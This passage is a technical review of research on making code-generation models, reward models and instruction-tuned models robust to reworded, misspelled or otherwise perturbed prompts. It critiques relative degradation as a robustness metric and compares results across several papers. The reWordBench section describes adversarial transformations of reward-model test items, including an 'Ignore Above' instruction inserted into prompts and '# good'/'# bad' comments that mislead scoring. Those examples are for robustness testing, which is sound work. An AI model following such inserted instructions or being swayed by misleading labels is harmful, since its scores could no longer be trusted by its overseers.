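The Montréal researchers fine-tuned five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained one of them, CodeLlama-7B, at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, which makes six configurations. The training data were 30,087 programming instructions with answers. The researchers used nine rules to alter the instructions and left the answers unchanged.

| Level | Perturbation types |
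|---|---|
| Character | Typos, swapped letters, changed capitals |
| Word | Inserted synonyms, substituted synonyms, changed word endings |
| Sentence | Back-translation, past tense, future tense |

For each configuration, they trained one model on clean instructions, one on each perturbation type, one on each perturbation level, and one on a mixture of all nine types. In these experiments, the altered instructions replaced the originals.

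They tested the models on short Python tasks, 161 from HumanEval and 427 from MBPP. A HumanEval task gives the name and inputs of a function, a description in English and usually some examples of correct output. The model writes the function, and unit tests check whether it works. The team's scores below are all for HumanEval because the paper's tables cover only that benchmark.

Some alterations may change the task itself. In one HumanEval problem, the function should check whether a list contains any two numbers closer together than a threshold. In the altered version, it should check that "any two numbers are closer together" than the threshold, which could mean every pair. The unit tests stay the same, so a model that follows this reading fails them, although the examples in the prompt still show what the function should do.

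### Relative degradation

The researchers score the models by pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves with a single attempt. It is a special case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model writes $n$ programs for a task and $c$ of them pass the tests, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all tasks. For $k=1$ this is simply $c/n$.

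Their measure of robustness is relative degradation, the share of its clean score that a model loses on altered prompts:

$$D=\frac{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{perturbed}}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The average solve rate across the six configurations is 40% with clean prompts and 30% with altered ones, a relative degradation of 25%.

| Fine-tuning | Clean pass@1 | Perturbed pass@1 | Relative degradation |
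|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Clean instructions | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Perturbed instructions | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Perturbed training reduced mean degradation from 12.8% to 8.2% but lowered clean pass@1 by one point. The last row appears to describe the models trained on all nine perturbation types and tested on prompts altered by the same nine, so it includes no unseen perturbations.

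Most of the improvement over the base models came from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning on clean instructions lowered mean degradation by 65 points, and perturbing the instructions lowered it by another 5. The team's strongest statistical result, an improvement in all 120 comparisons, compares fine-tuned models with base models, so it provides little evidence about the value of perturbed data.

The test set-up may also have contributed to the base models' collapse on altered prompts. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that CodeGen-2B, one of the five models, lost 17% of its HumanEval score when the descriptions were back-translated. In the Montréal tests, it started from almost the same clean score but lost 67% on the mixture of perturbation types. The mixture may well be harder than back-translation, but a gap this large suggests that the tests also differed in some other way, such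 as the layout of the prompts.

### Lower degradation with fewer tasks solved

The results for StarCoderBase-1B, one of the smallest models, reveal a flaw in relative degradation.

| Fine-tuning | Clean prompts | Prompts with typos | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean instructions | 21.3% | 17.5% | 17.8% |
| Instructions with typos | 18.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |

The second model, which was trained on typos, solved fewer tasks than the first from both clean prompts and prompts with typos, so no user would be better off with it. It still counts as much more robust if robustness is measured by degradation, which training on typos halved.

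Relative degradation depends only on the ratio of the perturbed score to the clean score. It falls whenever the clean score shrinks by a larger percentage, and here the clean score shrank by 13% and the perturbed score by 4%. A model that ignored the English description and used only the function's name and the examples would have zero degradation, however few tasks it solved. CodeGen-2B, the weakest of the fine-tuned models, has slightly negative degradation after clean training because it solved 13.8% of tasks from clean prompts and 14.3% from perturbed ones.

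The measure also captures only the net change. In the back-translation test of CodeGen-2B, the number of solved tasks fell from 23 to 19. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that the result changed in either direction for 10 tasks (6.1%). The model therefore stopped solving seven tasks and started solving three, so the net loss of four is less than half the number of results that changed.

### Transfer between levels

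For StarCoderBase-1B, the researchers give a full grid of pass@1 scores by level. All figures are percentages.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | Character | Word | Sentence | All types mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean instructions | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 | 17.9 |
| Character level | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 | 14.5 |
| Word level | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 | 15.0 |
| Sentence level | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 | 17.5 |
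| Mixture | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.7 |

Training on one level gave little or no help with the other two. Four of the six combinations scored lower than clean fine-tuning, and the other two gained 0.2 and 0.9 points, both on character-level changes. Character-level training did worst, with the model solving 15.2% of tasks with word-level changes, compared with 18.4% after clean fine-tuning and 18.5% after training on the mixture.

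Character-level training lowered the score on clean prompts by 3.4 points, about as much as it lowered the score on prompts with word-level changes. The model became worse at the task overall, possibly because it never saw an unperturbed instruction during fine-tuning. This differs from the two-feature example, where training on one kind of noise did not reduce clean accuracy but made the model depend on the feature that the noise left unchanged.

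The grid also conflicts with the team's advice to prefer character-level, word-level and mixed perturbations. They rated sentence-level training lowest because it did not significantly reduce relative degradation across the six configurations. But in StarCoderBase-1B, sentence-level training scored highest of the three single levels on clean prompts and on every perturbed test except character-level changes, where it came second. Its degradation looks unimpressive partly because its clean score stayed high. Word-level training had the lowest degradation on both word-level and sentence-level changes (3.5% and 1.8%), although clean fine-tuning scored about two points higher on both.

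Transfer among the three character-level types depended on which type was tested. On prompts with changed capitals, the model fine-tuned on clean instructions scored 14.8%, while the models trained on changed capitals and on swapped letters both scored 16.3%. On prompts with typos or swapped letters, the clean-trained model beat every model trained on a character-level type, including the one trained on the type being tested. Changed capitals hurt the clean-trained model most, so there was more lost performance to recover.

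The mixture comes closest to what a developer would use. It improved results on character-level changes by 2.3 points and made almost no difference elsewhere. But the team never left a perturbation type out of the mixture, so its scores don't show how a model trained this way would handle a perturbation it had not seen.

### Which configurations gained

The next table compares clean fine-tuning with training on the mixture. If a share $u$ of users' prompts is altered, and perturbed training lowers the score by $a$ points on clean prompts but raises it by $b$ points on altered ones, then perturbed training solves more tasks overall when $ub>(1-u)a$, or equivalently when $u>a/(a+b)$. The table's last column gives $a/(a+b)$, the share of altered prompts at which both models would solve equally many tasks.

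| Configuration | Clean pass@1 | Perturbed pass@1 | Share of altered prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 21.3 → 20.2 | 17.9 → 17.7 | Never pays off |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 25.3 → 24.3 | 23.6 → 23.8 | 83% |
| CodeGen-2B | 13.8 → 14.2 | 14.3 → 14.7 | Always pays off |
| CodeLlama-7B, 32-bit | 35.4 → 33.0 | 25.4 → 29.3 | 38% |
| CodeLlama-7B, 16-bit | 37.9 → 37.5 | 31.3 → 33.0 | 19% |
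| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 51.5 → 50.0 | 45.2 → 42.4 | Never pays off |

CodeLlama-7B benefited most from perturbed training. At 32 bits, its score on perturbed tasks rose by 3.9 points, and its degradation fell from 28.3% to 11.2%. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model, did worse on both original and perturbed prompts, and its degradation rose from 12.2% to 15.2%. Across the four configurations that didn't use CodeLlama, the average perturbed score fell by 0.6 points. Averaged over all six configurations, perturbed training improves the overall score only if at least about 65% of prompts are perturbed as heavily as those in the test.

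CodeLlama had the most room to improve, since the 32-bit version lost ten points on altered prompts after clean training. The training method may also matter, because the two configurations whose perturbed scores fell are the two in which the researchers updated all the weights. In the other four they used LoRA, which, like QLoRA, leaves the original weights fixed, and this may have limited the damage. Six configurations are too few to tell, especially as CodeLlama also had a much higher learning rate and more passes through the data than the rest.

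### How much of the data to alter

The team also varied the share of altered instructions in the training set. They used all nine perturbation types and tried seven values from 0% to 100%, drawing three random training sets for each value except 0% and 100%.

They found the best balance between clean accuracy and robustness at 50% to 70%. Clean pass@1 fell by less than 5 points, and relative degradation fell by up to 20 points, with the largest drop for CodeLlama at 70%. Below 30%, robustness improved less, and at 90% and above, clean accuracy fell more. The trend was not steady, though, and CodeGen-2B hardly changed beyond 50%.

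A loss of almost 5 points would be large for some of these models. StarCoderBase-1B solves only 21.3% of clean tasks, so it would fail nearly a quarter of the tasks it now solves. The recommended range is also based on relative degradation, which can improve simply because a model does worse on clean prompts. Raw scores on clean and perturbed prompts, weighted by how often users' prompts are altered, would be a better guide. The test also used the same nine perturbation types as the training data, so a different share of perturbed training data might work better for unseen types.

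To test the effect of dataset size, the researchers kept the altered share at 60% and trained on between a quarter and three times the original number of examples. Doubling the data reduced degradation by 25% to 35% in four of the six configurations without lowering clean accuracy. Tripling it helped no further, except in CodeGen-2B. With a quarter or half of the data, clean accuracy dropped by 15% to 25%, and degradation rose by 20% to 40%.

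These are percentages of small numbers. Doubling the data cut StarCoderBase-1B's degradation by 27%. If that degradation started near the 12% measured for the full mixture, the gap between clean and perturbed scores shrank from about 2.5 points to 1.8, or roughly one HumanEval task. The larger datasets presumably also meant more training steps, and the team reports no comparison with equally long training on clean text.

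### Small differences on 161 tasks

Each task is worth 0.6 points in these tests. A score of 20% has a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of tasks alone, though comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses HumanEval as a worked example, in which the smallest difference that can be reliably detected between two typical models is about 4 points, even with question-by-question comparison and averaging over repeated outputs. CodeLlama's gain of 3.9 points is close to that limit, and DeepSeek-Coder's loss of 2.8 points is below it.

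The typo example from StarCoderBase-1B is therefore stronger evidence of a flaw in the measure than of harm from typo training. All seven perturbed versions of this model with published scores did worse on clean prompts than the version trained on clean instructions, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But all seven are compared with the same baseline run, which may have scored well by luck.

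CodeLlama's results give some idea of how much scores can vary for reasons unrelated to perturbed training. After clean fine-tuning, the 32-bit version solved 25.4% of altered tasks and the 16-bit version solved 31.3%. This difference is larger than the gain from perturbed training in either version.

The researchers describe their random seeds inconsistently. In one place they write that five seeds gave similar results and that they report only one, and in another that they averaged over several. A score like 21.3% does not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 161, so it must be an average over several runs or several programs per task. Without the separate scores, it is hard to tell how much the results varied.

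Their significance tests compare relative degradation, so they share that measure's flaw. On the test that mixes all nine perturbation types, models trained on perturbed instructions degraded significantly less than models trained on clean ones when the team pooled character-level, word-level, sentence-level and mixed training (p = 0.014). When the team tested the four kinds of training separately, with six pairs of models each, none differed significantly from clean training.

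### Stronger models

The Montréal models date from 2022 to early 2024, and the best of them solved about half of HumanEval. Much stronger models released in 2025 still lose some accuracy on altered prompts. In *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that keyboard typos lowered GPT-5's HumanEval score from 97.6% to 87.8% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 98.2% to 95.1%. Paraphrases lowered their scores by 1.3 and 3.7 points, respectively.

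Yang and colleagues also trained open models with up to 32 billion parameters on altered prompts, by a method that needs no correct answers.

1. The model corrects the altered prompt. If the correction changes the prompt's length by more than half, the method discards it and keeps the altered version.
2. The model writes 64 programs from the corrected prompt. The method groups programs that have the same structure, ignoring variable names, and picks one from the largest group as the target.
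3. The model writes further programs from the altered prompt and receives a reward for resembling the target, producing a valid block of code and not repeating the prompt.

After 100 training steps, all three models scored higher on every combination of three benchmarks and three perturbation types. The average gain was 4.0 points for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, 3.5 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 3.0 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. On HumanEval with typos, the Qwen model rose from 79.9% to 81.7%, still far below its score of 91.5% without typos.

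Much of this gain may have little to do with perturbations. The method raised DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's scores on clean prompts by 3.2 points on average, nearly as much as on perturbed ones. The model's relative degradation under HumanEval typos was 17% both before and after training, with the later figure calculated from the two improved scores, even though the model solved more tasks with and without typos.

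For transfer, Yang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on paraphrased prompts and tested it on two other types.

| Test on HumanEval | Before training | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on the tested type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 53.0% | 53.7% | 55.5% |
| Synonyms | 54.3% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

They concluded that the improvement carries over to unseen perturbation types. The evidence is thin, because the gains are one task for typos and three for synonyms, out of 164. The method also trains on the test prompts, without their answers, so the model had already seen the programming tasks when it was tested on new perturbation types.

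Training for robustness need not reduce accuracy on unperturbed prompts. In *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) edited a single weight matrix in CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The edit is trained to bring the model's internal representation of a perturbed prompt closer to that of the original, with a penalty for changing the original's representation. Pass@1 on unperturbed prompts changed by less than one point. On other prompts with the same type of perturbation, the edit recovered about 30% of the lost accuracy on average, and 16% for rephrased sentences. Liu and colleagues tested only prompts on which the perturbation had caused a large drop, so part of the recovery may be chance, and they did not test other perturbation types.

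*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) also reports gains on both noisy and standard benchmarks, for AI agents that use tools. Only some of the practice runs for each task contained altered instructions or faulty tool responses, so the agents also practised under normal conditions.

In larger programming tasks, missing information may be a bigger problem than rewording. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on bug fixes and feature requests from real software projects in *RealSWE*. They rewrote formal problem reports in the casual style of actual users, keeping all the information, and ran four models three times on each version. On average, the share of bugs fixed did not change, and the share of features completed fell by a statistically insignificant 1.8 percentage points. Removing the description of the expected behavior lowered the share of bugs fixed by 8 percentage points.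 Training on reworded requests could help little here, because the rewording did little harm and the training would not supply the missing description.

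## Reward models trained on paraphrases

Most chatbot answers have no tests to pass or fail, as programs do, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score them. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers usually start with a language model that can already follow instructions and fine-tune it on responses that people have rated or compared.

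Developers then use the scores to improve other models. They can generate many responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling), fine-tune a model on responses chosen this way, or use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. All of these methods select for high scores, including scores that are high by mistake. If 64 responses are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, the top score is on average about 2.3 standard deviations too high. When the responses differ in quality, a worse response can outscore a better one because of how it is phrased.

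In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested reward models that watch a robot and score its progress on a task from 1 to 5. Rewording "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to start with "After picking radish" moved one model's score for the same behaviour from one end of the scale to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the same average error, 0.97 points, but different wordings of the goal produced both a failing and a passing score for 16% of attempts with Claude and 61% with Gemini. When the models chose the best of 20 attempts at a task, Claude's choices had an average true score of 3.98, while Gemini's averaged 3.22, barely above the 3.16 expected from choosing at random.

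### What reWordBench alters

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that training on one type of perturbation can help with very different ones. It starts from RewardBench, a standard test in which each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better response higher, so random guessing gets about 50% right.

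Wu and colleagues altered these items with 28 transformations. Some insert the text into a fixed template, some imitate noise from typing or speech recognition, and some apply to only one domain, such as code. The table shows eight of them, with the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a leading reward model in late 2024.

| Transformation | What changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | One word disappears from the prompt and from each response | 91% → 89% |
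| Keyboard typos | 30% of words get one wrong letter | 91% → 87% |
| Ignore Above | The prompt begins with the better response and an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% |
| Paraphrase | Llama 3 70B rewrites the prompt and both responses | 91% → 75% |
| Rot-13 | Every letter of the prompt moves 13 places in the alphabet | 91% → 66% |
| Look-alike letters | Letters from other alphabets replace Latin ones | 90% → 59% |
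| Swapped format | The right and wrong answers to a maths problem exchange layouts | 95% → 73% |
| Misleading comments | Each line of the right program ends in "# bad" and each line of the wrong one in "# good" | 93% → 22% |

Most transformations apply to both responses alike, so any loss of style should affect them equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Swapping the answer formats exposes a shortcut in RewardBench's maths items, where the right answer always appears in a box and the wrong one always follows an "# Answer" heading, so a model can do well by relying on the layout.

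Paraphrases were much harder than typos for this model, which is a reason to train on them, but Wu and colleagues had a more general one. Nobody can list all the ways inputs might vary, and they considered paraphrases general enough to stand in for many of these variations, yet easy to generate automatically.

### Two ways to use a paraphrase

Three reward models, starting from the same Llama 3 model, were trained on HelpSteer2, a collection of open-ended conversations with human ratings. Llama 3 70B paraphrased the responses. The prompts were left unchanged because paraphrasing them had worked less well in early experiments.

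Let $r(x,y)$ be the model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, let $s$ be the human rating, and let $\tilde y$ be the paraphrase of $y$. Standard training minimises the average of $(r(x,y)-s)^2$. The second model had the paraphrases as additional data with the same ratings, so its objective was the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\big(r(x,\tilde y)-s\big)^2.$$

The third model had a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently, which is a form of consistency regularisation:

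$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,\qquad \alpha=10.$$

Suppose people rated a response 3. Here are the losses for two possible pairs of scores.

| Score for the response | Score for its paraphrase | Loss with paraphrases as data | Loss with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.32 | 6.56 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

When paraphrases are used as training data, the first pair is better because both scores are close to the rating. The penalised objective favours the second pair because its scores agree, even though both are a full point too low. This objective compares the original's score with the rating, but compares the paraphrase's score only with the original's.

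The two objectives have more in common than they seem to. If the errors on the response and the paraphrase are $a$ and $b$, then

$$a^2+b^2=\tfrac12(a+b)^2+\tfrac12(a-b)^2.$$

Adding paraphrases as data therefore already penalises the gap between the two scores, with a weight of ½ instead of 10. Wu and colleagues are thus testing a much stronger penalty as well as a different kind of objective. Training a penalised model with a small $\alpha$ would help to separate the two effects, but they report full results only for $\alpha=10$.

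The rating term has to stay in the objective, because without it a reward model that gives every response the same score incurs no penalty. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that answers yes-or-no questions about medical images. After training only for agreement between paraphrases, the model answered "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

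### Robustness to transformations outside the training data

The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each of Wu and colleagues' models lost, on average, under transformations other than paraphrasing. None of the models had trained on these transformations.

| RewardBench subset | Standard | Paraphrases as data | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.9 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard (subtler differences) | 17.1 | 13.3 | 8.9 |
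| Safety | 9.1 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning (code and maths) | 21.9 | 19.3 | 16.6 |

Both methods reduced the drop in every subset, and the penalty reduced it more. On Chat and Chat Hard, the penalty cut the drop roughly in half.

Two of the 18 other transformations that apply to Chat resemble paraphrasing. Back-translation rewords a text, and converting text to speech and back has a similar effect. But the penalty reduced the average drop over all 18 by 7.6 points, which is more than improvement on those two alone could produce.

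Robustness also carried over from responses to prompts. Training altered only the responses, and Ignore Above alters only the prompt, yet the drop under Ignore Above shrank as $\alpha$ increased. Perhaps the penalised model relied less on words shared by the prompt and the response, since a paraphrase changes many of them. Wu and colleagues report no other unseen transformation separately for the models they trained, so it is unclear how much typos, templates and the rest each contribute to the average gain.

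### Lower accuracy on the original items

A model's accuracy can drop less on transformed inputs because it does worse on clean ones, as happened with some of the code models. The reward models' accuracies are less impressive than their drops. Each cell below gives accuracy on the original items, then on all transformed items, including paraphrases.

| Subset | Standard | Paraphrases as data | Penalty |
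|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Clean accuracy fell in all four subsets under both methods, by up to 4.8 points when paraphrases were used as training data and up to 5.7 with the penalty. On Chat, the penalty raised accuracy on transformed items by 4.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.1, so over 40% of the reduction in the gap between the two came from doing worse on the original items. By the break-even calculation used for the code models, the penalised model gets more Chat items right overall only if at least 42% of them are transformed as heavily as in the test. The figure is 54% for Chat Hard and 35% for Reasoning.

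Wu and colleagues consider accuracy on transformed items a better guide to a model's real quality, because models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. This argument is good for models near the top of the RewardBench rankings, but less convincing for the three they trained on HelpSteer2.

On Safety, both methods lowered accuracy even on transformed items. With paraphrases as data, the loss of accuracy under paraphrasing shrank from 11.8 points to 2.4, but under other transformations it shrank only from 9.1 to 7.4. Because clean accuracy had fallen by 4.8 points, accuracy across all transformed items fell from 75.3% to 72.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest that this happened because HelpSteer2 lacks explicit safety examples, but as they point out, the dataset has no explicit code or maths examples either, and Reasoning improved. Another possibility is that the standard model recognises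 refusals by stock phrases such as "I can't assist with that". Training on paraphrases would make it rely less on these phrases, which would raise accuracy on refusals worded differently but lower it on those that use the stock phrases.

Chat Hard shows nearly the opposite pattern. Subtracting each drop from clean accuracy gives the approximate accuracies. With the penalty, accuracy on unseen transformations rose from about 53.5% to 57.5%, while accuracy on paraphrases, which the model had trained on, fell from about 64% to 60%. This fall may be partly because the test also paraphrases the prompts, which the training did not. But better handling of paraphrases can hardly explain the gain on unseen transformations.

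Perhaps any strong constraint on the scores would have helped. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* proposes one that uses no altered text and keeps the scores in each training batch centred on zero, to help reward models generalise better to unseen inputs. Wu and colleagues did not compare their penalty with such a constraint, so their results do not show how much of the transfer depends on the paraphrases.

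### Why paraphrases and penalties might have a wider effect

The linear model from the first section suggests how paraphrases could contribute. If the score is a weighted sum of features, with weights $w$, and $\delta$ is the difference in features between a response and its paraphrase, the average penalty is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\delta)^2\big]=\alpha\,w^{\top}Cw,\qquad C=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^{\top}\big].$$

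This is the same penalty on weights that training noise produces, multiplied by $\alpha$. A typo rule does not penalize the weights for word order, sentence structure or vocabulary. A paraphrase can change all of these at once, along with punctuation and length, and each paraphrase changes them differently. The model therefore has to rely less on many surface features, which should also help with other transformations that change them. Paraphrases also follow no single rule that the model could detect and undo, as it could with swapped letters.

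A larger $\alpha$ shrinks these weights further. Training on paraphrases as data lets a feature that changes under paraphrasing keep a substantial weight if it helps predict the ratings. The penalty raises the training loss for such weights, so the model stops using some informative but unstable features. This would explain both the wider robustness and the drop in clean accuracy.

It is hard to find features that change under paraphrasing but carry no information about quality. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that repairing a reward model's internal features worked less well for paraphrases than for inserted patterns, probably because paraphrasing shifts features that also encode meaning.

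Wu and colleagues did not train a reward model on typos, so they have not shown that training on paraphrases transfers further than training on typos. The other evidence is mixed. Translation models fine-tuned on human rewordings became only slightly better at handling typos, and when Yang and colleagues trained a code model on paraphrases, it solved one more task with typos than before. Training on paraphrases may transfer better for scoring than for writing, because a reward model can ignore much of the wording of a response, while a translation or code model needs most of the details in its input.

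A penalty on disagreement does not always help, either. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) added one to a classifier of user requests, using copies altered by swapping, deleting or repeating words. Accuracy went from 91.56% to 90.92% on one dataset, which is within the noise. On another, a measure of the classifier's consistency fell from 66.5% to 58.8%. The paper suggests that ordinary training already grouped texts with the same label together, so the penalty added nothing, while the altered copies added noise. These copies also came from simple rules and varied much less than an LLM's paraphrases.

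### Choosing answers with the more robust model

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the penalised model is more useful in practice. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses, and the penalised and standard reward models each chose one. They did this for the prompts in RewardBench and for 3,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, another collection of instructions. In a third test, they fine-tuned one copy of the language model on each reward model's choices, then compared one new response from each copy. Llama 3 70B judged which response was better.

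The penalised model won more often in all three tests, with up to 59% of comparisons. LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, so Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis on pairs whose lengths differed by no more than three tokens. The penalised model then won 58% of comparisons on RewardBench prompts, 57% on UltraFeedback prompts and 52% after fine-tuning. Each figure is based on only 100 to 250 pairs, which gives a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so the 52% could easily be due to chance.

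The penalised model chose better responses than the standard one in these tests, even though the prompts were unaltered and it had been less accurate on unaltered items. This supports the view that RewardBench accuracy is an incomplete measure of a reward model's quality. Picking the top-scoring response out of 64 favours responses that the model has greatly overrated. A model that reacts less to wording may make fewer of these extreme errors, even if it misjudges ordinary pairs more often.

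The choice of judge is a weakness because the same Llama model wrote the training paraphrases, so the same bias could affect both. Wu and colleagues compared the penalised model only with the standard one, so the tests don't show whether adding the paraphrases to the training data would have worked as well.

### Later reward models

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of training data on the same transformations. Wu and colleagues had not released their dataset, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its description, with 23 transformations. Their method, Crome, uses an LLM to name the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and adds two kinds of pairs to the training data.

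- An answer and a rewritten version that is better or worse in one of these qualities. The model has to prefer the better one.
- Two answers paired with an unrelated question. The model has to score them equally, since neither answers the question.

The training data contain none of the test transformations. The table gives accuracy for three models that are built on Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers from other questions.

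| Training | Unseen pairs from the training source | RewardBench | Rebuilt reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome raised accuracy on transformed items by 12.7 points without the loss on RewardBench that Wu and colleagues' methods caused. About half of the gain probably reflects a better reward model overall, since accuracy on the original items rose by 6.6 points. The gain also depends partly on the LLM that writes the new answers, and was 7.9 points with Gemma 3 27B in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

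Srivastava and colleagues also tried dropping the pairs with unrelated questions and using pairs of an answer and its paraphrase instead, again training the model to score both equally. This worked better than having no equal-score pairs, but it was not the best version on either benchmark. They argue that a paraphrase can accidentally change an answer's content and that its changes in style don't reflect the variety found in real use. Crome's design resembles the mixture that worked best in fact-checking, where the model also needed examples of both changes that matter and changes that don't.

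Another approach searches for the reward model's own mistakes, so the developer does not have to choose a perturbation type in advance. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) does this in four steps.

1. Take the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best, on the grounds that these influence it most.
2. Write a new version of the good answer one token at a time. At each step, choose from the likely next tokens one that keeps the reward model's score low. For the bad answer, use a model trained to prefer bad answers and push the score up.
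3. Keep only the versions that the reward model ranks wrongly.
4. Add them to the training data with the correct ranking and train the reward model again.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained models on two safety datasets with four perturbations: padding, harmful words in capitals, repeated harmful phrases and misspelled harmful words. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than standard ones, but not when harmful words were in capitals. The method added only about 10% to the training data, while RRM made the dataset eight times as large. Accuracy on unperturbed text fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other, or by 3 and 9 of the 512 test pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that the models are robust in general, for example to paraphrases in different styles, because no search of this kind can find every failure.

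Jeung and colleagues used the penalty again in their work on robots. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that processes images and text, to predict the ratings, and penalized variance in its scores across several wordings of the same goal. The table shows the percentage of attempts that received both failing and passing scores, depending on how the goal was worded.

| Model | Synonyms | Changed sentence structure | Goal described instead of action, or the reverse |
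|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 7.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained with the penalty | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| RoboReward-4B | 3.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |

The penalised model improved greatly on the untrained model, but its average error also fell, from about 1.0 points to between 0.2 and 0.4, so it had learned the scoring task itself. RoboReward-4B is a fairer comparison because other researchers had already trained it on robot attempts with ratings. The penalised model did slightly worse than RoboReward-4B on synonyms and about three points better on the other two kinds of rewording. Jeung and colleagues give no results for training on the same paraphrases without the penalty and do not say whether any kind of rewording was missing from the training data.

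## Instruction tuning on noisy prompts

A newly pretrained language model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions. Instruction tuning fine-tunes the model on many pairs of an instruction and a good response to teach it to follow instructions. The training instructions are mostly clean, but users' prompts are often noisy, so several groups have tried training on noisy instructions.

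None of the experiments below trains a model on some perturbation types and tests it on others. The closest are a test on new prompt formats from a family seen in training and a test on ordinary text from new sources.

### Six kinds of noise in the instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, combined three public collections into 122,806 examples and altered the instructions by six rules.

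| Rule | "Name the three largest cities in southern France" could become |
|---|---|
| Delete stop words | Name three largest cities southern France |
| Shuffle a quarter of the words | Name southern three largest cities in the France |
| Delete a quarter of the words | Name the three cities in southern |
| Replace a quarter with BERT's guesses | Name the three largest towns in northern France |
| Insert BERT's guesses | Name the three largest old cities in southern central France |
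| Misspell a quarter of the words | Name the thre largest citeis in southern France |

The perturbations changed the instructions but not the responses or any accompanying text, such as a paragraph to summarise. As a result, some responses no longer matched their instructions. For example, BERT fills a blank with a plausible word without seeing the original, so it can replace "southern" with "northern".

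They fine-tuned two sizes each of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions altered. They tested the models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects), BIG-Bench Hard (23 reasoning tasks) and GSM8K (school maths problems), altering the instructions by the same six rules. The models trained on altered instructions had therefore already seen all six types of alteration, with about 5,000 examples of each even at the 25% level.

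The first figure in each cell of the table is accuracy after tuning on clean instructions, and the second is accuracy after tuning on altered instructions only.

| Model | Test instructions | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Clean | 74.3 → 74.3 | 66.8 → 66.6 | 80.6 → 80.0 |
| Qwen 7B | All altered | 68.9 → 69.2 | 50.6 → 53.8 | 44.6 → 45.1 |
| Llama 8B | Clean | 65.8 → 66.0 | 63.0 → 66.2 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
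| Llama 8B | All altered | 60.7 → 61.2 | 56.5 → 56.8 | 28.1 → 27.8 |
| Qwen 72B | Clean | 85.8 → 85.8 | 83.8 → 83.6 | 90.0 → 90.2 |
| Qwen 72B | All altered | 80.5 → 80.6 | 70.8 → 70.8 | 55.0 → 55.9 |
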